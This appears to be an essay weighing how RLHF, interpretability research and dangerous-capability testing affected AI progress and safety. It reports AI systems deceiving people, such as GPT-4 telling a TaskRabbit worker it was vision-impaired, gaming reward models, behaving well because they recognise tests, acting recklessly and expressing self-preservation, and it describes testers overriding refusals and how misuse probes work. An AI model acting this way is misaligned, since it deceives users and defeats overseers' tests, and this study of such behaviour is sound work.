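Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion figure after Habryka explained how broadly he was counting investment. That amount is 2% of $500 billion or 5% of $200 billion. They still disagreed about how much sooner it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Christiano guessed that 2–5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. He put the effect of the whole ChatGPT release at one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

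A simple model comes close to both estimates. Suppose that investment doubles every year, and that a lasting increase raises it by a fraction x in every later year. The industry then reaches any given level of spending s years sooner, where

2^s = 1 + x, so s = ln(1 + x) / ln 2

If x is 2%, s is 0.029 years (about 1.5 weeks), and if x is 5%, it is 0.070 years (about 3.7 weeks). These figures are close to Christiano's range for the release. Habryka got a larger number mainly because he thought the new money would go much more directly into building AGI than most AI spending did, so he counted each new dollar as three to five dollars.

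| Effective rise in investment | Weeks gained if investment doubles every year | Weeks gained if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| 15% (5%, counted three times) | 10.5 | 21 |
| 25% (5%, counted five times) | 17 | 34 |

Habryka's multiplier is enough to explain the difference between Christiano's range and his own. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies, and for the extra investment attracting further investment. He acknowledged that he knew little about this, and called an earlier version of the multiplier a random guess.

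The result also depends on the size of the whole industry. One participant thought Habryka's totals were too high. If four technology companies each invested $50 billion in AI, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would have about 55,000 of its 100,000 to 200,000 staff working on AI. The participant instead guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. Adding the $100 billion that Habryka assigned to start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion. On that total, $10 billion is a 6.7% increase, worth 4.9 weeks.

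Another assumption in the model is that spending alone drives progress. If half of progress comes from things that more money doesn't speed up, such as researchers slowly learning what works, the gain is about half as large.

The estimate depends most on the assumption that the rise in spending was permanent. If ChatGPT added $10 billion in 2023 and nothing afterwards, and the industry started at $200 billion a year and doubled annually, it would be spending $1,600 billion a year three years later, and the extra $10 billion would equal about two days of spending. Christiano suggests that GPT-4 would soon have had the same effect on investors anyway, in which case ChatGPT raised spending for only three and a half months. A 5% rise over that period equals five days of spending at the rates of early 2023, and less than one day at the rates of three years later. His suggestion therefore reduces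 the estimate more than any plausible change to the $10 billion would. It is also hard to test, because a company that starts a large AI programme a few months early may lead its rivals to do the same, and they may all stay at a higher level of spending.

Christiano separately guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress during that period by a few tenths of a percent, and had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not in the top ten.

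### Whether supervised training would have been enough

These estimates are for ChatGPT, not for RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures. Christiano would attribute much less to it, because he thought supervised training would have worked nearly as well. Most of the evidence on this comes from 2022 and 2023 models, which are several generations old but are the right ones for judging ChatGPT.

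Labellers clearly preferred the RLHF model in OpenAI's own tests of InstructGPT, but they still chose the supervised model of the same size about 27% of the time. A free chatbot as good as the supervised model would probably still have attracted public interest.

The two models that OpenAI offered developers just before ChatGPT provide an imperfect natural experiment. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. A participant who had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 found it unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT far better at dialogue on the day it came out. However, OpenAI may have used newer data for text-davinci-003, so RLHF may not explain the whole difference. Text-davinci-002 is a guide to what OpenAI could do without a reward model. But because it was trained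 on highly rated outputs, which some participants counted as a kind of reinforcement learning, it is a poor guide to what OpenAI could have done if nobody had thought of collecting people's ratings.

The best evidence for Christiano's view came out in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of text-davinci-003 65% of the time, and as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. OpenAI had used more than ten times as many examples for the supervised stage of InstructGPT. So a company with a strong enough language model could have made it pleasant to talk to quite cheaply. But *LIMA* also reports that the model responded safely to only 80% of a small set of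 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent.

That weakness matters, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care more about its worst answer than its average one. *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) makes this central to the case that alignment work speeds up AI. Nielsen compares ChatGPT with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. The comparison is weak, since supervised training in 2022 could produce a much better behaved chatbot than Tay.

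Another Microsoft chatbot provided a closer test in February 2023, when the company began trying out a chat version of its Bing search engine, known by its internal name, Sydney. It produced threats against some users and a declaration of love for a journalist. Habryka relied on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the next-best method gave an "economically unviable" product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that two models without RLHF, text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, did not. Sydney is also hard to compare with ChatGPT because it could search the web, and users tried to steer it by publishing pages for it to find.

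Microsoft capped conversations with Sydney at five exchanges, kept the chatbot running and later renamed it Copilot. The bad behaviour therefore set the product back but didn't end it, and it didn't keep AI out of the news. The episode does support one of Habryka's points, that tests on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a model will behave when thousands of people are trying to provoke it.

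Later comparisons of supervised and reinforcement learning mostly use rewards for checkable answers rather than human preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. The model reached 72.6% after supervised training on answers from the larger R1 model, and 47.0% after reinforcement learning applied to it directly. But R1 had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, and in 2022 few developers had a comparable model to copy.

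On this evidence, supervised training would probably have produced a popular chatbot at about the same time, with more embarrassing failures. A reasonable guess is that RLHF accounted for between a tenth and a third of ChatGPT's effect. That is a speedup of one to nine days on Christiano's figures for the release, and of about six days to five weeks on Habryka's.

### Other harms

Habryka also worried about how many companies were in the race. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the labs that had led until then, and expected regulation to be much harder once both were committed to AI. Christiano agreed that new entrants might matter more than the lost weeks. Another participant replied that very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and that sudden visible progress makes the public more willing to support regulation. This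 has some support, since the British government set up its AI Safety Institute within a year of ChatGPT's release. But if a chatbot without RLHF would have brought Google and Microsoft in anyway, RLHF wasn't responsible for either the race or the institute.

Another complaint is that RLHF hides problems. It trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to a human judge but leaves behaviour that looks fine and isn't, so developers may feel safer than they should. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with a deliberately weak judge whose mistakes a stronger judge can catch, and that this makes realistic failures easier to study. He also doubted that developers without RLHF would have looked for a deeper solution, since they would have had many other hacks to try first. He seems right about that, and text-davinci-002 was arguably one of those hacks.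 His reply is less convincing about false confidence, because a method that removes more of the visible problems can also hide more of the remaining ones.

Some critics think RLHF makes models more dangerous than imitation does. One commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text stays close to the probabilities of the real world, whereas RLHF shifts them in ways that nobody understands. The commenter linked this to an Anthropic study in which models trained with RLHF expressed a desire for self-preservation. Another participant pointed out that the study found much the same behaviour in large models without RLHF. A well-known example of a model's answers losing their variety also turned out to come from text-davinci-002, which was trained with supervised learning rather than RLHF. Christiano did accept one danger distinctive to RLHF, that a model rewarded for high ratings may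 learn to manipulate the people who give them.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) makes a broader argument that would hold even if RLHF worked perfectly. Nielsen thinks the main danger of superhuman AI is the power it would give its users, for example through new weapons, whether or not the AI itself stays under control. He argues that alignment brings that power sooner by making AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and that other people can then remove the safeguards. He cites a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that fine-tuning an openly available model to give far more help with making pandemic agents cost only a few hundred dollars.

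This is a serious argument against relying on alignment alone, but a weaker criticism of RLHF in particular, because it applies equally to supervised training and anything else that makes AI useful. Nielsen calls RLHF's role in ChatGPT's launch crucial but doesn't estimate how much it sped up commercial AI. Christiano himself thought the stronger charge against safety researchers was that they had helped train language models at all.

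### What the early work made possible

Christiano's main defence is that RLHF was a base for more ambitious methods, such as debate, that he had wanted from the start. It is hard to interest anyone in the flaws of RLHF before somebody has built it, and building it helped researchers understand which complicated schemes were practical.

He also gave the best reply, which is that most of the follow-up work did not go well on models of GPT-3's generation and seemed to start working only on later ones. He had expected debate, and methods that break a hard question into easier ones, to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the required model size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on something better suited to small models.

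A second defence is that if RLHF had been held back, people would have kept underestimating AI, then discovered its abilities all at once and abruptly increased their spending. Christiano preferred a world in which training the first transformative system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because the cheaper world has more room for a sudden jump. He expected this effect to cancel most of the benefit of any delay. A commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush, and that more capable AI also helps reckless people. Without such an agreement, Christiano's argument has some force, but it can't add much to the case for RLHF, because if RLHF sped AI up by only a few days, holding it back would have left only a few days of extra progress to surprise people.

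The early work on RLHF mostly brought the technique forward, so its harm and benefit depend on how much it sped up commercial AI and alignment research. Speeding up commercial AI by a few days would be a small harm if the work also brought useful alignment research forward by even a few months. Christiano's admission about model size makes a gain of a few months doubtful, but researchers still gained engineering experience they could use as soon as larger models arrived. The early work was probably slightly beneficial, but someone who accepts Habryka's multiplier and thinks the follow-up research could have waited could reasonably conclude the opposite.

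## Whether interpretability research has changed a decision about a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, which might reveal problems that RLHF hides. Anthropic has published interpretability results with many of its models since September 2025, and both Anthropic and Google use one of the simplest interpretability tools to catch people misusing their models. There is no publicly documented case of interpretability results delaying or stopping a release. In most of the known cases where a developer used interpretability to make a decision about a model, it would probably have made the same decision from the model's behaviour alone.

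### How the tools work

When a language model processes text, each layer turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers but can't tell directly what they mean.

A linear probe is a formula that checks the activations for one concept. To detect requests for help with hacking, researchers collect activations from hacking requests and from harmless ones. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that hacking requests get high scores and harmless requests get low ones:

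score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, and w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. The model computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers take the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, or the averages over two contrasting sets, and subtract one from the other to get a direction v. While the model is running, they push its activations along that direction or against it:

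h_new = h − αv

If v points from "this is a conversation" towards "this is a test", subtracting αv should make the model act more as it would in a conversation. A small α does nothing, and a very large one makes the model write nonsense.

Researchers can only use a probe or a steering direction if they already have a concept in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts that nobody has specified. Single neurons are a poor guide to these, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and mixes them together. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

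h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for nearly all features. Training keeps the rebuilding error small while penalising the use of many features. Researchers, or another AI model, then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

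Circuit tracing follows how features activate one another. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a few circuits, all by hand.

### A scale of influence

Developers report a model's tests and safeguards in a system card. In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, white-box tests, which use the model's internals, fill 26 of the 65 pages on alignment, according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*. This shows that Anthropic took up the research, but not that the results changed anything. The table separates four degrees of influence, and only the last two are outcomes.

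| Influence | What counts | Clearest public example |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | The developer publishes the result in a system card | Claude models since Sonnet 4.5 |
| Informed a risk judgement | The result makes the developer more or less confident that a model is safe | Tests of whether Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because it recognised a test |
| Changed training or a safeguard | The developer trains or protects the model differently | Probes in misuse filters |
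| Delayed or stopped a release | The developer holds the model back | None |

### Models that recognise a test

Before releasing Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic tested it in 100 invented situations designed to prompt misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. It never misbehaved, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers investigated whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

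They first used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. On the tempting prompts, features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity grew most during training. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from subtracting activations on pairs of contrasting prompts. Suppressing any of the 14 made the model remark on tests less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the situations. Suppressing ten random features with the same force produced no misbehaviour, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

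The experiment can't establish that the model's true rate of misbehaviour is 8%. The researchers chose the steering strength to make effects as visible as possible, and 8–9% was the highest of 14 results, most of which were 5% or lower. It also doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was safer than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the situations without any steering. With only 100 prompts, a count of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%. The researchers also found that the natural activity of these features predicted only a small part of the variation in the model's behaviour.

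Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and judged it "very likely" one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The company would have known that its tests had a problem even without looking inside the model, because the model kept writing that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were partly due to its recognising tests (Fortune, 2025). The text was also enough to reveal the problem in Anthropic's next model, Haiku 4.5, which remarked on being tested so often that the company withheld the full results of a set of tests, according to a passage of the system card that Willison quotes.

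The white-box work gave a rough idea of how much Sonnet 4.5's behaviour depended on recognising the tests. The model did not behave worse in any of the experiments than models Anthropic had already released, which was reassuring. Anthropic would probably have released it on the basis of behavioural tests alone, but with a less confident verdict. A long delay to build more realistic tests seems unlikely, because Anthropic had released Sonnet 4 with a higher measured rate of misbehaviour, though a more cautious company might have waited.

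### Later Claude models

The same experiment was less conclusive for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Suppressing test recognition made the model modestly more willing to help with misuse, according to the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggested that the model might be more helpful to real wrongdoers than it was in tests. Another explanation was that the model detects misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users. Mowshowitz wrote that it should not be hard to test which explanation was right.

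According to the blogger kingjinsight in *What is this*, Opus 4.7, which followed in April, became more deceptive when its recognition that it was being tested was suppressed. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions at the time. This makes it less likely that the actions were innocent mistakes, which ought to matter for judging the risk. Anthropic released both models despite these findings.

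Its overall verdicts have also changed little. The card for Opus 4.8, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, rated alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", the same rating as the two previous models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reported no new concerning alignment properties. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, partly because the card underestimates how often the model recognises tests.

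The white-box tests may still have been useful even though the verdicts stayed the same, if a more worrying result would have changed them. But outsiders don't know what result, if any, would have led Anthropic to hold one of these models back.

The case for interpretability should also get stronger as models improve. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test, which alerted testers to the problem. Mythos 5 did not always write this, and a model that never did would leave behavioural testers without that warning. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of alignment. What Anthropic would have decided from behaviour alone in 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to how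 much interpretability will matter in 2027.

### Bad training data in Opus 4.6

The best candidate for a change in training comes from a newer tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded descriptions that made the rebuilding accurate:

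loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the text never mentions, so the researchers look for themes that recur and check them with other methods.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model kept treating the user as someone whose first language was not English. One prompt that drew a Russian answer contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when researchers changed the word to "champagne". The descriptions led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

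A developer that finds such data has an obvious reason to repair or remove it, though the discovery is not in itself evidence that Anthropic did. Anthropic would probably have found the data from the model's behaviour alone. Anyone who saw Russian answers to English prompts could easily have automated a search of the training data for mismatched languages. The tool may have saved Anthropic days or weeks, and it might save much more time on a fault with less obvious symptoms.

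### Filters against misuse

Probes have had a clearer effect on safeguards. In January 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported on probes designed to detect attempts to use Gemini in cyber attacks. Probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, so the researchers designed new versions. They said their findings had informed probes in the Gemini models that the public uses. In the same month Anthropic described a filter that combines probes with separate classifier models and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that need more computation. Anthropic said this took about 40 times less computation than running its strongest classifier on everything, and the filter refused only 0.05% of live traffic.

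Anthropic had already built filters under its safety framework that read the text of conversations, and Google could have done the same. Without probes, both companies would very likely still have had filters, but these would have cost more, covered fewer conversations or blocked more harmless requests. Probes therefore did change a safeguard, though fairly modestly.

OpenAI's work on persona features is further from any product. In June 2025 its researchers reported that training GPT-4o on narrowly bad answers, such as insecure computer code, could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Using an SAE, they found a "toxic persona" feature that became more active in these models. Strengthening the feature increased misbehaviour and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour, so the researchers proposed monitoring it during training as an early warning. They also found that a short round of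 training on good answers corrected the misbehaviour, which a developer could have discovered without looking inside the model. Because the researchers had caused the misbehaviour on purpose, the work is evidence for a possible safeguard but doesn't show that OpenAI changed a decision.

### The auditing game

System cards rarely allow a fair comparison between auditors who can look inside a model and auditors who can't. Anthropic came closer in early 2025 with a game in which four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective. The objective, which Anthropic's researchers had trained into the model, was to give the kinds of answers that reward models wrongly score highly, even if users would not want them. For instance, the model had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate.

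Three of the teams had the model's training data and its weights, which let them use interpretability tools. All three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

The result shows that more access helped, but not how much interpretability contributed. The losing team had neither the model's weights nor its training data, which included documents about the flaws the model was exploiting. Adding a fifth team with the data but not the weights would have made a better test. Amodei is suitably careful in his summary, saying only that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

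Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, liked the experiment but raised another problem with it in a 2025 conversation with Josh Clymer of Redwood Research (Nanda and Clymer, *White-box Methods for AI Control*). He called it "a bit of an unfair comparison" because researchers had spent a year getting good at SAEs and had not put similar effort into investigating models from the outside. He added that once people knew how the winners had done it, they worked out how to do the same without SAEs.

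Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since had AI agents investigate the same model. Even without the training data, agents with the new tool found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents with other tools. This is better evidence that looking inside a model helps, but it still concerns a single flaw that Anthropic had planted, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

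### Why DeepMind's team changed course

Nanda's team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 it published the results of a practical test of detecting harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompts not seen in training. Ordinary linear probes did this almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few SAE features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped that cleaner concepts would help.

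When Clymer asked whether the team had given up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Nanda said "Basically." He still thought SAEs were worth keeping as a tool, but that their successes so far did not justify how much work the field was putting into them. He had also stopped believing that the right SAE would reveal a model's true set of concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes similar trouble among other researchers, with different teams finding different features in the same model and a feature labelled "God" that might respond to any vaguely religious text.

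At the end of 2025 the team announced a broader change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda said he had learned little in the first half of 2024 because the team was measuring how well SAEs reconstructed activations, not whether they were useful. When it tried practical tasks, the team found that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but that probes and steering worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The team now starts from a problem that matters for safety, picks a proxy task on current models, and tries the simplest method first. Researchers can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything useful.

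Nanda's favourite example was the work on Sonnet 4.5. He argued that subtracting activations on one pair of prompts worked there, and that the ambitious attempt to reverse-engineer models contributed nothing. Subtraction did work, but saying that the ambitious approach contributed nothing goes a little too far. Researchers used an SAE to find that features for fake content grew during training, and suppressing one of those features also made the model behave worse. This fits Nanda's own finding that SAEs are useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

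Potts (2025), an academic sympathetic to interpretability, reviewed the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and could not point to a success story in safety. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree that year, OpenAI noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large teams of adversarial testers in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, was an early example of tests failing in roughly that way.

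### The case for ambition

Amodei had set out a much more hopeful view in April 2025. He wanted a kind of brain scan for models that would reliably find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he said he would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. He feared that this would be too late, because AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

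Amodei and Nanda disagree less about whether understanding models is valuable than about how to achieve it in time. Nanda thinks research aimed purely at understanding could well pay off, but said he would find it much less promising if he expected AGI within two years. Amodei sees short timelines as a reason to spend more on it. Nanda's approach has the better record on problems with a known symptom. The argument for ambitious research is strongest when a model has learned to hide a fault nobody suspects, because a probe needs examples of what it is supposed to find.

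Amodei also gave a reason why interpretability should not change training too often. He sees it as an independent check on a model, and if developers trained directly on its results, a model might learn to pass the check without becoming safer. So a shortage of cases in which white-box results changed training is partly what a careful developer would want. This reasoning wouldn't excuse a shortage of cases in which they changed release decisions, because an independent check is only useful if a developer is prepared to act on it.

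In July 2026 Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey published a paper on representations that a model could put into words but often doesn't. The Indian Express' *AI 'thinking' words it never says* (2026) describes their main finding, a small set of internal patterns in Claude models that they call the J-space. Each pattern corresponds to a word and can be active while the model writes about something else. The patterns emerged during training without anyone designing them. If the finding holds up, auditors could use the patterns to check whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. So far no developer has cited this result as a reason for a decision. Anthropic's goal for 2027 looks out of reach, since the date is close and one of the company's best new tools still produces false details.

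### Whether the field needed the safety community

Chris Olah has the strongest claim to have started the kind of interpretability research that tries to understand everything inside a model. He pursued it at Google, then at OpenAI, and then at Anthropic, which he co-founded. He also had early ties to the safety community, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others. Amodei is Olah's friend and business partner, so he is not a neutral judge of Olah's importance. But he acknowledges that people have tried to explain neural networks for almost as long as the networks have existed, and he claims only that Olah was unusual in proposing a comprehensive effort.

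Even without him, researchers would certainly have worked on explaining AI. Potts points to work from 2013 in which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus studied what an image classifier responded to and used what they learned to build a better one. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed linear probes for neural networks in 2016. From 2017 to 2021 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a programme on explainable AI for people who have to decide whether to trust a system's output. There was also commercial demand, since some laws require lenders to explain their decisions. Amodei hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic an advantage in industries with such requirements.

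Most of that work, though, is meant to explain single decisions, such as why a model refused a loan or flagged a vehicle. The banks and soldiers who want those explanations don't need to know whether the model would behave differently if it thought nobody was testing it. People who worried about deceptive AI had a particular reason to ask that, and to want the tools ready before the problem was serious.

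The history of SAEs suggests that the safety community contributed more through effort than through ideas. In 2021 an academic group that included Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic about severe AI risk, used a closely related method to find concepts inside a language model. The method became a major research programme only in 2023, when Anthropic and another group published SAE results within weeks of each other. The other group also had ties to the safety community, so the two discoveries may not have been independent. By 2026 the field had enough people that several could more easily reach the same idea independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that Chalnev independently reached nearly the same method as theirs.

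Without the safety community, probes would probably have appeared at about the same time, and companies would have used them in filters perhaps a year or two later than they did. Frontier developers might have built large interpretability teams three to five years later, once customers or regulators demanded them. Audits for hidden misbehaviour are the hardest to imagine without the community. These estimates are judgements from thin evidence. If they are right, the community deserves least credit for probes, the tool that has most clearly changed a safeguard.

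Interpretability research has also had the side effect of influencing how models are designed. Anthropic's interpretability team discovered "induction heads", a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns, and Potts lists this discovery among the results that helped others design better models. The designs it led to were alternatives to the standard kind of language model and have not replaced it, so any speedup to AI was probably small. Potts wants more results of this sort, and advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety" to win over colleagues who doubt its value. If it does, interpretability will depend less on the AI safety community that built it up, and more of its results will make models stronger.

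## Where testing for dangerous capabilities came from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example by planning a cyber attack, explaining how to make a biological weapon, or acting outside human control. Testers need to see how the model behaves but not how it works inside, so outsiders can run these tests much more easily than they can do interpretability research. In 2018 no AI company was publicly testing language models in this way. By the end of 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government all were. The safety community seems to have been essential to tests of whether AI could act on its own against people's wishes. It mattered less for tests of hacking and weapons, because other specialists already had most of the skills.

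### The parts of a test

The best-documented early tests came from ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the non-profit that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) started from a threat model, an account of how an AI system could do great harm. They imagined a system that could earn money, buy computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when a plan failed. Thousands of copies running for years might do damage that testing a single copy would not reveal. The system wouldn't have to break out of its developer's computers, because a thief might copy it first.

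The researchers then turned the threat into 12 tasks. The easiest was to find a password in a computer's files. One of the hardest was to get a real student's university login with a phishing email. The student had agreed, and the researchers intercepted the emails and played the student's part. They chose tasks that were easier than surviving in the real world, so that a model that failed most of them would be very unlikely to survive there.

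The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Kinniment and colleagues connected GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to software that let the models run commands and, in most versions, browse the web and hand subtasks to fresh copies of themselves. When a model refused to continue, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task". This happened ten times in one phishing attempt. The researchers did not fine-tune the models, although they expected that fine-tuning could make them substantially more competent.

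How reassuring it is when a model fails a test depends on elicitation, which is how well the testers draw out what the model can do. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model with that ability would fail the test one time in ten, a failure cuts the chance to about 0.5%. If, with a poor set-up, such a model would fail six times in ten, a failure cuts the chance only to about 3%.

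A test also needs a threshold, a level of performance at which the developer must act, for example by improving its security or stopping training. For ARC Evals this was the full ability to survive and replicate, and the models were far below it. Four combinations of model and software attempted all 12 tasks and completed only the easiest. In the phishing attempt, the model researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target. ARC Evals concluded that casual users without access to fine-tuning were highly unlikely to get these models close to the threshold. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models unless developers also tested during training.

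Beth Barnes, who ran the team, told Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* how its testing differs from ordinary benchmarking. Benchmarks often measure whatever is easy to collect and score, whereas her team started from a possible disaster and worked back to something it could measure. She said medical exams indicate reasonably well whether a person will make a good doctor, but much less well whether a model will.

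### How companies began testing

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the next nine months while outside researchers studied possible misuse, including whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI had no agreed threshold for holding the model back and did so before anyone had measured much, but it set a precedent for studying a model's dangers before releasing it. Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, had contributed to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that grew out of a workshop in Oxford.

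In 2021 OpenAI published a hazard analysis of Codex, a model that writes computer code. As part of the analysis, OpenAI considered whether Codex would help people write malicious software, and judged that it did not materially lower the barrier. Heidy Khlaaf, who worked on the analysis, came from safety engineering, a field that developed around aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people. The analysis was therefore not the work of the AI safety community alone.

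ARC Evals introduced the question of whether a model might escape human control. According to its early home page, the project was advised by Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, one of the community's main funders. Barnes had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, where she ran experiments on debate. The team tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release, and OpenAI reported the GPT-4 results in March 2023. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When a worker from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals found the model ineffective at replicating itself and gathering resources, though it had not tested the final version.

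These tests fell well short of an independent safety inspection. Barnes later told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't describe her group's work up to then as meaningful oversight. The group had worked under confidentiality agreements and had no formal right to warn anyone about what it found. She thought of the tests as prototypes that a government or a larger auditor might one day take over. In December 2023 the team became a separate non-profit called METR. It also helped develop the safety policies that companies began to publish that year.

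*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) turned these scattered efforts into a general programme. It listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber attack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-range planning, AI development, a model's awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The paper argued that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it had harmful aims. It also argued that worrying results should be grounds for delaying or pausing training as well as release.

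Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. Staff at three leading developers had helped write the proposal that developers do this testing, so the companies' later uptake is less surprising. Some of the companies had already begun. In February 2023 Jade Leung and Steven Adler of OpenAI had organised a one-day workshop on such tests with Anne le Roux, and DeepMind was running a game in which a model had to trick a person into saying a particular word.

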